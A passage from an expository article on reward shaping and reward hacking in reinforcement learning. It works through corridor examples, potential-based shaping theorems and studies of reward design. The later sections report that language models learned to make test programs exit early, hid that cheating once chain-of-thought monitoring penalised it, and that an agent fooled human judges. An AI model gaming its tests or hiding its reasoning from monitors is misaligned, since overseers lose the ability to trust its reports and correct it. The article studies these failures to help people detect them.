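Laud and DeJong then proved a bound on learning time for an algorithm of their own. In each new state, the algorithm tries every plan of length H often enough to choose the first action, fixes that choice and moves on. The number of episodes it needs grows exponentially with H. It also depends on how many states a good policy visits, but not on the total number of states in the task. The bound assumes that every episode starts in the same state, that episode length and reward size are limited, and that the algorithm is given H. Laud and DeJong say the bound extends to several starting states.

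The corridor has 2 plans of length 1, 32 of length 5, and about 10¹⁵ of length 50. These counts can greatly overstate how hard it is to reach the goal by chance. The random walker reaches a goal 50 cells away in 2,550 steps on average because it can undo a step left with a single step right. The counts are more realistic when every step left sends the agent back to cell 0.

Laud and DeJong trained a simulated two-legged walker with Q-learning to see whether a shorter horizon also helps an ordinary learner. The walker's goal was to walk as far as possible in an episode of about 30 actions. They used a shaping reward that had worked well before, and delivered the reward's average after every action, every 5 actions or every 15 actions. They also trained the walker without the shaping reward.

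| Shaping reward delivered | Episodes until the walker averaged 11 metres |
|---|---|
| After every action | 1,400 |
| Every 5 actions | 2,700 |
| Every 15 actions | 4,500 |
| Never | 7,000 |

The order is as predicted, but the delay may not explain the whole difference. The walker received the average for each interval, not the sum, so longer intervals also reduced the total shaping reward. Shaping cut the training needed by four-fifths, but the walker also reached 11 metres without it.

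### Rewards that need no lookahead

*Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) proves a theorem about the short end of this scale, for tasks in which the agent sees only part of its situation and has to remember the rest. If the reward is dense in two particular senses, neither of which concerns how often it arrives, an agent that always takes the action with the highest expected immediate reward is optimal.

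Both use a *reward machine*, a device with a finite number of memory states that computes rewards from the agent's observations and actions. A reward is *structurally dense* if at least one such machine reproduces the expected return of every policy, and if every machine that does so must keep track of everything in the past that helps predict the next observation and reward. It is *potentially dense* if no potential-based shaping could improve the policy of always choosing the action with the highest immediate reward.

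The proof builds on the V* example. Structural density means that the current observation and the machine's memory together describe the situation completely, so the agent faces an ordinary task with finitely many states. This task has a V*, and shaping with it would make the one-step policy optimal. Potential density means that no potential can improve the one-step policy, so the policy must already be optimal.

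The theorem therefore follows mostly from the second definition, and it is more useful for classifying tasks than as a discovery about learning. It assumes finitely many states, actions and observations, and a discount factor below 1. Malegaonkar and colleagues note that the theorem describes the best policy for a task and does not predict whether a learning method will find that policy.

In one of their experiments, the agent watches a sequence of ten symbols and then has to repeat it in reverse, with a reward of 1/10 for each correct symbol. The agent doesn't need to look ahead, but it has to remember the sequence. Of five kinds of network with memory, two got the whole sequence right about 91% of the time, one did so 35% of the time, and the other two almost never did. This is a real defence of some heavily shaped agents, because even when the reward shows every mistake immediately, the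 agent still has to work out from images or memory which situation it is in.

Another of their tasks shows that a shaping reward can make learning harder even when it leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The agent must follow an invisible path across a grid to a visible goal. A step off the path sends it back to the start, and the path changes every episode. Malegaonkar and colleagues trained the five networks with four rewards.

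| Reward | Success rates of the five networks |
|---|---|
| 1 for reaching the goal | 14% to 20% |
| The same, plus 0.1 per step of progress along the path | 26% to 75% |
| The same as the first, plus a tiny reward for re-entering known squares | 2% to 7% |
| The same as the first, minus 1/128 per step off the path | 0% |

The last two additions do not have the potential-based form, but they were small or avoidable enough to leave the optimal policy unchanged. With the penalty, the networks learned to stay on familiar safe squares, and none reached the goal in 20 million steps. The rewards for progress and for re-entering known squares were designed to be about equally frequent, yet the progress reward raised the success rate and the re-entry reward lowered it. So we can't judge how much the agent had left to learn from whether the optimal policy is unchanged or how often the reward arrives.

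### Parts of the environment the agent can skip

A shaping reward can also reduce how much of the environment the agent has to search. Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, give the example of a maze where the agent starts in the middle. Without any information about where the goal is, the agent has to search both halves. With even a fairly rough estimate of V*, it can rule out one half and search only the rest, which they call the effective state space.

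The proof is for a modified version of UCBVI, an algorithm that encourages exploration by adding a bonus to its value estimates for actions it has rarely tried. The modified version is given an approximation of V*, written Ṽ, and a number β large enough that V* never exceeds βṼ. It scales the bonuses by Ṽ and caps its value estimate for each state at βṼ. Because the cap is never below the true value, the best action in a state always looks at least as good as it is. An action that leads to a state with a low cap soon looks worse, so the agent stops trying it and never visits the states it could only have reached that way.

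For example, suppose the corridor has five more cells, −1 to −5, to the left of cell 0. V* is 0.656 in cell 0 and 0.590 in cell −1. If the cap in cell −1 is 20% above its true value, a step left from cell 0 can be worth at most 0.64, which is less than the 0.656 for a step right, so the agent can ignore all five new cells. If the cap is 50% too high, a step left might be worth 0.80, so the agent has to try it.

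Gupta and colleagues measure learning by *regret*, the total return the agent loses over training compared with the optimal policy. The main term in their bound grows with the square root of the number of remaining states, rather than of all states as in the standard bound. They assume fixed-length episodes without discounting, rewards between 0 and 1, a known reward function, and states that can each occur at only one step of an episode. Their algorithm uses Ṽ in its bonuses and caps instead of adding it to the reward, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to an ordinary learner that receives F. They also say that practitioners rarely use potential-based shaping and mostly design rewards by hand, without its guarantee.

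In simulations, shaping helped a lot in a double corridor, where the agent started in the middle and half the cells were irrelevant, but much less in a single corridor, where all exploration led the same way anyway. The estimate Ṽ was V* multiplied in each state by a random factor. Errors of up to a factor of 1.2 or 1.5 made little difference to learning, while very large ones slowed it, especially in the corridors, which offer few alternative routes. An estimate can therefore be fairly inaccurate and still remove much of the search.

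### What a rough potential leaves to learn

A designer who could write down V* for a difficult task would have little need for reinforcement learning. The potential is usually a guess at V*, such as the distance to the goal or the number of milestones passed. An agent that succeeds with a rough guess may have found most of the solution itself.

Suppose the goal is 50 cells away and the designer knows only a few checkpoints. The potential is 0 at the start and rises at each checkpoint. Until the agent reaches the first one, the shaping reward is 0 and the agent has to wander.

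| Distance to the first checkpoint or goal | Average steps before the first non-zero reward |
|---|---|
| 50 cells (no checkpoints) | 2,550 |
| 25 cells | 650 |
| 10 cells | 110 |
| 1 cell | 2 |

The theorem applies equally to every row. With checkpoints 25 cells apart, the agent still has to find its way through each half of the corridor, which could be a considerable achievement in a large maze. Ng and colleagues tested a similar potential on a grid where the agent had to collect numbered flags in order. The potential depended on how many flags the agent had collected, so it got credit for each flag but no directions to the next one. The list of story events in the *Pokémon Red* reward gave similar help, but it was not potential-based.

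But even a potential that looks rough can contain the whole solution. On an open grid without flags, where each step gave a reward of −1 and a move succeeded with probability 0.8, Ng and colleagues set the potential to minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. They also tried half that potential, which is a poor estimate of V*. With the full potential, the total reward is −1 + 1.25 = 0.25 for a successful step towards the goal and −2.25 for a step away. With half the potential, the rewards are −0.375 and −1.625. In both cases, a step towards the goal gives more reward than a step away everywhere on the grid, so an agent that looks one step ahead can solve the task. In a maze with a dead end close to the goal, the same formula would draw the agent into the dead end, and the agent would have to learn the way round despite the shaping.

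A judge who has the formula should therefore check how well the immediate reward ranks the actions in the states that matter, which is more important than how close the potential comes to V* in size. If the right action nearly always gets the highest immediate reward, the agent had little to learn about the route, although it may still have had to learn to see, remember or control its body. If the immediate reward is often uninformative or misleading, success is stronger evidence about the learning method.

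Some potentials are worse than none. By Wiewiora's equivalence, a potential that is too low in the wrong places amounts to starting the agent with pessimistic estimates, and the agent can then take exponentially long to find the goal. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a subtler problem. With γ = 0.9, a step that raises the potential from 0.50 to 0.51 earns 0.9 × 0.51 − 0.50 = −0.041, so the agent loses reward by making progress. If its estimates all start at 0, that step now looks worse than any action it hasn't tried. Subtracting 0.5 from the potential of every state except the end states changes the reward for this step to 0.9 × 0.01 − 0 = 0.009, and the reward for the opposite step to 0.9 × 0 − 0.01 = −0.01. The shift leaves the optimal policies unchanged, but the paper's experiments, including some with deep networks,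 show that a well-chosen shift can speed up learning.

The source of the potential also matters. Bahrpeyma reviews methods that build potentials from the agent's own improving value estimates, and others that take guidance from demonstrations or from a model that can interpret images. The theorem extends to potentials that change during training, as long as each state's potential is evaluated when the agent visits it. If an agent learns its own potential, as Konidaris and Barto proposed, the shaping is part of what it has learned. But a potential taken from the value function of an earlier, successful agent may be very close to V*, even though no person wrote the solution down. The inventory should therefore record the source of a potential as well as its formula.

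## Checking that the reward still asks for the intended task

Most designers shape rewards by hand, without the potential-based form, so a bonus for apparent progress can change which policy is best. When it does, a better learning method takes the agent further from the intended task. Anyone judging the agent's success therefore needs to check which behaviour the reward favours, as well as how much it helps the agent learn.

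### A bonus worth more than the goal

In the first corridor reward, the goal is ten steps away and gives 1, each step towards it gives 0.1, a step back gives nothing, and γ = 0.99. An agent that walks to the goal has a return of 1.87. An agent that steps forth and back from the start for ever collects a bonus on every second step:

0.1 × (1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …) = 0.1 ÷ (1 − γ²) ≈ 5.03

An agent that first walks to cell 9 and turns back there gets the 5.41 mentioned earlier. A smaller bonus can make the goal the better choice. With a bonus of b, an agent in cell 9 gets 1 + b for stepping to the goal and bγ ÷ (1 − γ²) for turning back and alternating forever. Stepping to the goal gives more only if b is below about 0.0205.

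| Bonus per step right | Return for walking to the goal | Return for the best loop |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 0.54 |
| 0.02 | 1.10 | 1.08 |
| 0.03 | 1.20 | 1.62 |
| 0.10 | 1.87 | 5.41 |

The limit depends on the discount factor. With γ = 0.999, distant bonuses count for more and the limit drops to about 0.002. A designer who raises γ to help with a longer task can therefore make looping worthwhile without changing the reward. A large reward at the goal does not always prevent this. In an undiscounted example from Klassen, an agent gets 2 for a step forward, loses 1 for a step back and gets 100 for reaching the goal, so it can collect an unlimited total by going back and forth forever.

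Potential-based shaping removes the incentive to loop. Suppose the potential is 0.1 times the cell number, and 0 at the goal. The step from cell 8 to cell 9 earns 0.99 × 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.091, and the step back earns 0.99 × 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.108, so the agent loses slightly more than it gained. Shaping adds the same total to every policy from a given starting cell. From cell 0 that total is 0, so looping for ever is still worth 0 and walking to the goal is still worth 0.91.

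The 1999 theorem also states that no other form of added reward is safe in every environment. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) helps explain why. It shows that a bounded added reward is potential-based exactly when it gives the same discounted total along every endless path from the same starting state. Any other added reward must give a higher total on some path B than on some path A from the same start, say by 0.5. If the agent can choose between them and the task's own reward is 0.3 higher on A, the combined reward is 0.2 higher on B, so the agent takes the wrong path.

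The original proof assumed the designer knows nothing about the environment, so that any state might lead to any other. Jenner and colleagues showed that the converse often holds even if the designer knows some moves are impossible, such as jumps between distant squares of a grid.

A bonus that isn't potential-based can still be harmless in a particular environment. For example, a bonus of 0.02 per step right leaves the best policy in this corridor unchanged. Unlike a potential-based bonus, this one needs to be checked again whenever the layout or the discount factor changes. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises the full set of reward changes that preserve optimal policies.

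### The bicycle, the boat and the brick

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, wanted an agent to balance on a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded it for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. Part of each circle led towards the goal and earned reward, and the rest brought no penalty, as in the corridor. According to Bahrpeyma, this failure motivated the 1999 theorem.

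OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case, which comes from a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. The reward was the game's score. Players earn points by hitting targets along the route and get nothing directly for progress around the course. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect how well a player raced. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly hit three targets as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored 20% higher on average than human players.

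*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes the points for targets as a shaping reward that lacks the potential-based form. I agree, but the theorem alone would not have solved the problem. It guarantees that potential-based shaping doesn't change which policies are optimal under the task reward, and here someone would first have had to write a separate reward for finishing the race.

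Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another. With a reward only for stacking, the arm learned nothing, so they added rewards for the stages before it:

| Stage | Reward |
|---|---|
| Fingers positioned around the first brick | 0.125 |
| First brick at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
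| Bricks stacked | 1 |

The full version also gave smaller rewards that grew as the fingers approached the first brick and as that brick approached the second. The designers reasoned that a brick 3 cm above the table had to be in the gripper. But during development they calculated the grasping reward from the wrong point on the brick, and the arm learned to flip the brick instead of lifting it. Krakovna and colleagues explain that the reward depended on the height of the brick's bottom face, which a flip raises.

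In another failed version, the arm held the brick and never stacked it, because stacking meant losing the reward for grasping before receiving the reward for stacking. This problem differs from the loops because stacking was the better policy. With the amounts in the table, holding the brick for a whole 150-step episode earns at most 37.5 for the grasp, while agents that stacked reliably had average returns above 100. But the first small changes towards stacking lowered the return. A reward can therefore train the wrong behaviour even when the intended behaviour would earn the most.

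Popov and colleagues eventually trained agents that stacked the bricks from 95.5% of 1,000 random starting positions. They also found that they could drop every intermediate reward by starting training episodes at random points along the path of an agent that could already do the task. This removed the loopholes in the shaping reward, but the starting states now helped the agent instead, so an inventory of the help it received should include them.

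### Bonuses the agent can collect only once

Every loop described so far depends on a bonus that the agent can collect repeatedly. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a football agent that gets a bonus for touching the ball, and might learn to touch it and move away again and again instead of trying to win. If the designer rewards only the first touch in each episode, the agent gains nothing by repeating it. Under the *Pokémon Red* reward, an agent got a bonus only once per episode for each story event or new square, but it got one every time it healed, and this healing term kept one agent in a cave.

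One-off bonuses can still change which policy is best, but they can only reduce its task return by a limited amount. If all the bonuses in an episode add up to at most B, the best policy under the shaped reward falls short of the best possible task return by at most B. If it fell further short, the bonuses couldn't make up for the loss.

For example, suppose the corridor is extended to the left, the reward for steps is removed, and a one-time bonus of 0.1 is placed five cells to the left of the start. Fetching the bonus delays the goal by ten steps, which reduces the goal's value from 0.914 to 0.826, a loss of 0.087. The bonus is worth 0.096 after discounting, so the best policy is to fetch it and then go to the goal. If the agent could collect the same bonus every other step, it would never go to the goal.

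A designer can also make a bonus safe by subtracting it later. Potential-based shaping does this immediately, since each step subtracts the potential that the previous step added. Bahrpeyma describes a more general method, generalised reward matching, which can subtract each bonus at any later point before the episode ends. To cancel a bonus of 0.1 after ten steps with γ = 0.99, it has to subtract 0.1 ÷ 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.111. The method was designed for exploration bonuses. In grid experiments, leaving these bonuses uncorrected led to worse final policies.

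### Where the guarantee fails in practice

When a paper calls its shaping "potential-based", a judge can check whether the code meets the conditions of the proof, because training often breaks them.

One condition is that the term γⁿΦ(sₙ), left over in the proof at the end of the episode, must not depend on what the agent did. Suppose the potential in the corridor is the cell number, with 0 at the goal, and a time limit ends each episode after 25 steps. An agent that is in cell 9 when time runs out keeps 0.99²⁵ × 9 = 7.00, while an agent that reaches the goal gets 0.91, so the best policy is to wait next to the goal.

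Setting the potential of end states to 0 prevents this only if the rule also covers the state in which a time limit cuts the episode off, as Henrik Müller and Daniel Kudenko stress in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. The agent in the corridor then has to give the potential back on its last step, so it gains nothing by waiting.

Following the rule doesn't guarantee that the agent will learn the task in a reasonable time. In one of Müller and Kudenko's experiments, an agent had to cross a grid to a goal in the opposite corner, with a reward of −1 per step and a limit of 250 steps. They shifted the potential to make early learning easier, as described in the previous section. For an agent whose estimates started at 0, this lowered the potential of every ordinary state by 20, so a step into any end state brought a large positive reward.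 Some agents learned the task very quickly. Others got stuck moving in and out of a state where an earlier episode had run out of time, and did not learn the task in 250,000 steps.

Potentials that change during training also cause trouble. Devlin and Kudenko's 2012 proof covers them only if the shaping reward uses each state's potential from when the agent visited it. But many deep learning methods store past steps and train on them repeatedly. If the program updates the potential of only one of the two states in a stored step, the shaping rewards no longer cancel.

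For example, suppose the potential was 0.1 times the cell number when the agent stepped between cells 8 and 9, and has since doubled. If the shaping reward is calculated with the old potential for the state the agent leaves and the doubled potential for the state it enters, the step right gives a reward of 0.99 × 1.8 − 0.8 = 0.982, and the step left gives 0.99 × 1.6 − 0.9 = 0.684. Both rewards are positive, so the agent can again accumulate reward by moving back and forth between the two cells.

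*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) cites the 2012 proof to justify improving the potential throughout training. Bahrpeyma writes that the method also recalculates the rewards of stored steps, and regards the guarantee as unconfirmed. If the method updates only one potential in each stored step, the proof doesn't apply. If it updates both, the shaping is potential-based at any moment, but each update gives the agent a slightly different problem, which the proof doesn't cover. If the potential depends on the agent's value estimates or stored experience, the guarantee may hold only for a larger problem whose states include the learner's contents, which isn't the problem the designer set.

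Finally, the theorem guarantees that shaping preserves the best policies, but not that a neural network will learn one of them, so the trained agent's behaviour still needs to be measured. Müller and Kudenko also tried their shifts, which leave the best policy unchanged, on a deep network that had to balance a pole on a moving cart. The network learned the task fairly well without shaping and better with some of the shifts, but with others its performance stayed close to zero.

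### When a reward can be hacked

Even if the shaping is perfect, the task reward may be a poor stand-in, or *proxy*, for the *true reward*, which measures what the designer wants. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of when this is dangerous. A proxy and a true reward are *hackable* if there are two policies such that the first has a higher return under the proxy and the second has a higher return under the true reward. If no such pair exists, switching to a policy with a higher proxy return never lowers the true return.

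Their example is a robot that can clean any combination of three rooms. Each room it cleans has a value, and the values in the proxy reward may be wrong.

| True values of attic, bedroom, kitchen | Proxy values | Hackable? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes: the proxy prefers the attic alone to the other two rooms |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes: the proxy prefers attic and bedroom to the kitchen alone |

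A proxy can therefore leave out a room or ignore differences between rooms, as long as what it leaves out matters less than what it keeps. But the two safe cases are safe only because the robot either always cleans a room or never does. If it can also clean a room with some probability, the pair in the first row becomes hackable. A robot that cleans only the attic, 60% of the time, scores 0.6 by both measures. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time scores 0.5 by the proxy and 1.5 by the true values. The first robot scores higher by the proxy but lower by the true values.

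The main theorem of Skalse and colleagues says that this always happens. If the agent can choose any policy, including random ones, the only proxies that cannot be hacked are those that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does, apart from useless ones that give every policy the same return. (They assume that the true reward itself distinguishes between some policies.)

A policy's return is the sum of the rewards for each action in each state, weighted by how often the policy takes that action there, with later visits discounted. If we treat these frequencies as coordinates, each policy is a point, and each reward function has a direction in which return rises fastest. If two reward functions have different directions, a small move can raise the return under one and lower it under the other. An agent that can vary its action probabilities freely can make that move by changing its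 policy. Restricting it to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't prevent this, because small moves in every direction are still possible. If the agent has only a finite list of policies, there is always a safe proxy that ranks them differently from the true reward.

Potential-based shaping passes this test because it preserves the ranking of all policies. Almost every other reward a designer might write fails it, so the test is of limited use. Skalse and colleagues admit that their definition is arguably too strict. It counts a dishwashing reward as hackable because some policy would wash the dishes badly and solve climate change, though no learner is likely to find that policy. They also point out that a hackable reward is far from certain to be hacked.

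*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition of reward hacking that is easier to apply because it compares the trained agent with a base policy, such as typical human driving, and doesn't require a judge to consider every possible policy. In its traffic example, the true reward is based on the total commuting time of all vehicles, and the proxy is their average speed. Self-driving cars trained on the proxy learned to block the on-ramps of a highway, so traffic already on the highway moved freely while the cars on the ramps stopped completely. This counts as reward hacking because the total commuting time was worse than with ordinary human drivers.

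### Stronger learners and flawed rewards

Krakovna and colleagues warned in 2020 that a very good learning algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a poorer one would miss. In 2022 Alexander Pan and colleagues tested this by deliberately writing flawed rewards for several simulated environments. Skalse and colleagues report that training on these rewards led to hacking in five of the nine settings. Pan and colleagues found that more capable agents often got more proxy reward and less true reward than weaker ones. Sometimes the true reward rose at first and then collapsed while the proxy kept rising. The experiments show that a reward that works with one learner may fail with a better one, but five in nine is not an estimate of how often ordinary rewards fail, because Pan and colleagues chose the flaws themselves.

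Reward hacking also occurs in the training of leading language models, even when the reward is sparse. In March 2025 OpenAI described a reasoning model that it had rewarded for passing tests on programming tasks. The model learned to make programs exit early so that some tests never ran. A weaker model that could read the first model's written reasoning caught far more of this cheating than one that saw only its actions. When OpenAI penalised reasoning about cheating, the model learned to cheat without mentioning it.

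In November 2025 Anthropic reported an experiment that used programming tasks it knew a model could cheat on, taken from its own production training. Its researchers gave a model information about the possible cheats and trained it on these tasks, and the model learned to use the cheats. Both reports concern training, so they don't show how often a released model cheats. But they show that leading laboratories were still writing rewards with loopholes, and that their models could learn to exploit them.

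### Four checks on the reward

The simplest check is to score the agent by the task metric, such as the share of races finished or the share of rides that reach the goal. The metric should be separate from the reward, because if both share a flaw, the check won't reveal it. Scoring saved versions of the agent from different stages of training also helps, since an agent can pass halfway through and have learned to exploit the reward by the end. A return that rises while the task metric falls is a clear warning of this.

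A judge can also check whether the reward formula lets the agent collect reward in a loop. For each positive term, the judge checks whether the agent can earn it more than once and how much reward it loses getting back into position. Rewards for healing a creature, touching a ball or hitting a target that reappears all fail this test unless something offsets the gain.

Jenner and colleagues offer a more exact test for the shaping part of the reward, which compares the discounted totals of two different two-step routes with the same start and end. If the totals differ, the shaping isn't potential-based. In the corridor with a bonus of 0.1 per step right, going right and then left from cell 5 earns 0.1, while going left and then right earns 0.099. The repaired reward, which also subtracts 0.1 for a step left, fails too, because the two routes earn 0.001 and −0.001. But going back and forth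 for ever is now worth only about 0.05 in total, far less than the goal. A failed test therefore gives the judge a reason to calculate what the loop is worth, but doesn't prove that the agent will use it.

Careful designers miss flaws of this kind. Knox, Allievi and colleagues developed eight simple sanity checks for reward functions in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*. They applied the checks to published reward functions for self-driving cars and found flaws in nearly all of them.

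Watching episodes can reveal problems that nobody thought to measure. The circling bicycle, the burning boat and the flipped brick would be obvious within seconds. The most useful episodes to watch are those with the highest returns, along with a few chosen at random. It helps to know what return a straightforward solution would get. In the corridor it would get 1.87, so a return of 5.41 should raise suspicion. For a language model, watching means reading what it wrote and did, including any changes to the tests. People who watch can still be fooled. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that placed a simulated hand between the camera and a ball, so that the people judging it thought the hand was grasping the ball.

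If the task has a small version, a computer can often find its best policy exactly and so remove any doubt about the learning method. A standard way is value iteration. It starts with a value of 0 for every state and repeatedly replaces each value with the best available total of immediate reward and discounted next value:

V(s) ← max over actions of [reward + γV(s′)]

It stops when the values hardly change. In the corridor with the bonus of 0.1, the value of cell 9 settles at 4.97. The goal is worth only 1.1 from there, so the best action in cell 9 is to step left. This shows, before any training run, that the reward is wrong. The small version must keep the discount factor, the time limit and anything that reappears, because a loop may give more reward than reaching the goal only when these all match the full task.

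## How designers choose a reward, and how far it matches their intent

A published reward function is usually the last of several. The designer writes one, trains an agent, watches what it does, changes a weight in the function and trains again. Papers normally print only the final version, so readers don't know how many others the designer discarded, or why.

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 practitioners at two large companies and two American research universities who had designed a reward in the past year. Of these, 22 had refined their latest reward by trial and error. Eighteen had judged a reward by watching the trained agent, and only two had scored example episodes. When the agent's progress stalled, 13 changed the reward and 11 changed the learning algorithm or its settings.

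### Ranking 5,196 rewards

Booth and colleagues then ran experiments in Hungry Thirsty, a small grid with food in one corner, water in another and some walls. An episode lasts 200 steps, and on each step the agent moves one square, eats or drinks. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step. It can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty. Drinking at the water ends its thirst, which returns with probability 0.1 on each later step. The task metric is the number of steps without hunger, so a good agent eats until it is thirsty, goes to drink and then returns to the food.

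The reward depends only on whether the agent is hungry and whether it is thirsty, so four numbers define it. In order, they are the rewards for being hungry and thirsty, hungry but not thirsty, thirsty but not hungry, and neither. The task metric corresponds to [0, 0, 1, 1]. The researchers chose each number from nine values between −1 and 1 and dropped combinations that clearly favoured staying at the water, which left 5,196 rewards. They trained ten Q-learning agents on each reward and counted the hunger-free steps over all 2,000 training episodes. They then repeated the experiment with one setting changed.

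If some rewards were simply better than others, they would rank high under both settings. Kendall's tau measures how closely two rankings agree. Without ties, it is the share of pairs that the two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones.

| Settings compared | Number of rewards | Kendall's tau |
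|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor 0.8 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| The other four pairs of algorithms | 107 | −0.08 to −0.01 |

PPO, A2C and DDQN are common methods for training neural networks. They are too slow to run on thousands of rewards, so these rows use 107 rewards that experts wrote. A tau of 0.07 means the two rankings agree on only about 53 or 54 of every 100 pairs.

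The reward [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1] gave one of the largest differences between DDQN and A2C agents. Over 5,000 episodes, DDQN agents trained on it averaged 232,055 hunger-free steps, and A2C agents averaged 107. Because the researchers had picked out an extreme case, they ran it another 30 times. The gap shrank but remained large, at roughly 139,000 steps against 15,000.

Booth and colleagues call this *reward overfitting*. A reward is overfitted if it beats some other reward under the conditions in which the designer tuned it, but loses to that reward over a wider range of algorithms, settings and environments.

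The rows for the discount factor mix two effects, because a new discount factor can also change which policy is best under a reward. The comparison of algorithms is cleaner, since all 107 rewards favour the right behaviour in at least the easy layouts. Each score is an average over only ten runs, so chance differences between runs also push these figures towards zero, and the true agreement is probably somewhat higher than the table shows. For both PPO and A2C, the best of the 107 rewards was the task metric itself, with no shaping.

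### Thirty experts and a small grid

To see how people choose rewards, Booth and colleagues gave 30 experts an hour to train the best Hungry Thirsty agent they could, and offered a small prize for the ten best agents. Seventeen of the experts were doctoral students, and all 30 had done research with reinforcement learning or passed an in-depth course on it. Each chose a reward, an algorithm and its settings. Every available algorithm could learn from the task metric alone, so nobody needed to shape the reward, but 97% of the experts did. On average, the experts tried about four different rewards.

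The researchers used value iteration to find the best policy under each submitted reward, then compared its score on the task metric with the best possible score. Of the 30 rewards, 25 passed when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 passed when they were in opposite corners. So 16 experts (53%) had submitted a reward that encouraged the wrong behaviour in at least one layout.

One of them, P25, reasoned aloud that it was best to be neither hungry nor thirsty, worst to be both, and better to be free of thirst than of hunger. P25 therefore chose the reward [−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0]. The best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever. We can see why with a rough calculation for the harder layout of a 4×4 grid, where the food is nine steps from the water.

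| Behaviour | Reward, without discounting |
|---|---|
| Walk to the food, hungry but not thirsty | 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 |
| Eat until thirst returns, about 10 steps | 10 × 1.0 = 10 |
| Walk back, hungry and thirsty | 9 × −1.0 = −9 |
| The whole trip of 28 steps | 3.7, or 0.13 per step |
| Stay at the water and drink | 0.17 to 0.3 per step |

The last figure depends on whether thirst can return between two drinks. The calculation also makes the trip look better than it is, because the agent has a 61% chance of getting thirsty before it reaches the food.

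P25 had ranked the four situations from best to worst and turned the ranking into numbers. Most of the experts (83%) reasoned this way at some point, while only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. P23 warned that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the agent at the water. But P23's reward gave 0.5 for that state, and it failed when food and water were in opposite corners.

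The researchers also looked for overfitting among the 22 experts who had tried several rewards and submitted one that passed in the easy layouts. They retrained agents on every reward these experts had tried, using standard versions of DDQN, PPO and A2C. For 15 of the 22, a rejected reward beat the expert's final choice by at least 20,000 hunger-free steps with one or more of the algorithms. P20, for example, rejected a reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN and submitted one that scored 1,031.

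This second result is weaker than the first. The threshold of 20,000 steps is only four steps per episode over 5,000 episodes, and an expert with three rejected rewards had nine chances to cross it. The test also left out the algorithm settings that the expert had chosen. The result shows that many final rewards were not the best choice for other learners, but it does not show that tuning was the cause.

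The experts had only an hour to work on a toy problem, and a designer with a week would probably notice an agent that never leaves the water. Booth and colleagues also point out that they studied only one task, for which the metric was known. In many real tasks, the metric is hard to write down, and nobody can compute the best policy to check the reward against.

### Rewards that prefer a crash

Published rewards for self-driving cars have similar problems. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on the subject. Thirteen clearly used shaping, for example by rewarding the car for staying near the centre of its lane or penalising it for changing lanes. The reviewers studied eight of these in detail, and none separated the shaping from the reward for driving well. Eight teams told the reviewers how they had designed their rewards, and all had used trial and error.

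One check compares the return for a trip that ends in a crash halfway with the return for staying parked. Knox and colleagues could calculate both for nine of the papers, and in seven of them the crash had the higher return, presumably because the reward for half a journey outweighed the penalty for crashing.

A reward can pass this check and still encourage far too much risk. Suppose a car gets 10 for arriving, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing. On average, it scores higher by driving than by parking if it crashes on fewer than one trip in six. Knox and colleagues did the same calculation for the nine published rewards and converted the results into distances per crash. Even under the strictest reward, driving scored higher than parking for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. The calculations ignore discounting,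 which nearly all the papers used in training, and one of the rewards was for a racing game.

The reviewers nevertheless found no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the trained agents' behaviour. They suspect that designers had removed them by trial and error, adjusting the reward's weights whenever they saw a disaster until it stopped. The rewards still ranked some crashes above staying parked. A reward tuned this way may stop producing acceptable behaviour when someone trains the agent for longer or uses a better algorithm.

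### The search that nobody counts as training

When a designer chooses a reward by trial and error, there are two learning processes. The agent adjusts its policy to get more reward, while the designer adjusts the reward to get better behaviour. Papers usually report only the agent's part as training. If a designer tries 40 rewards, trains an agent on each for a million steps and publishes the last one, the paper will report a million training steps. The whole search used 40 million steps and 40 human judgements about what was still wrong.

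If each new reward has an independent 5% chance of producing the intended behaviour, a designer who tries 40 rewards has an 87% chance of getting that behaviour at least once. Because the designer selected the final run for its success, that run may make the learning method look more reliable than it is. An inventory of the designer's help should therefore include the number of rewards tried and the evidence used to choose between them.

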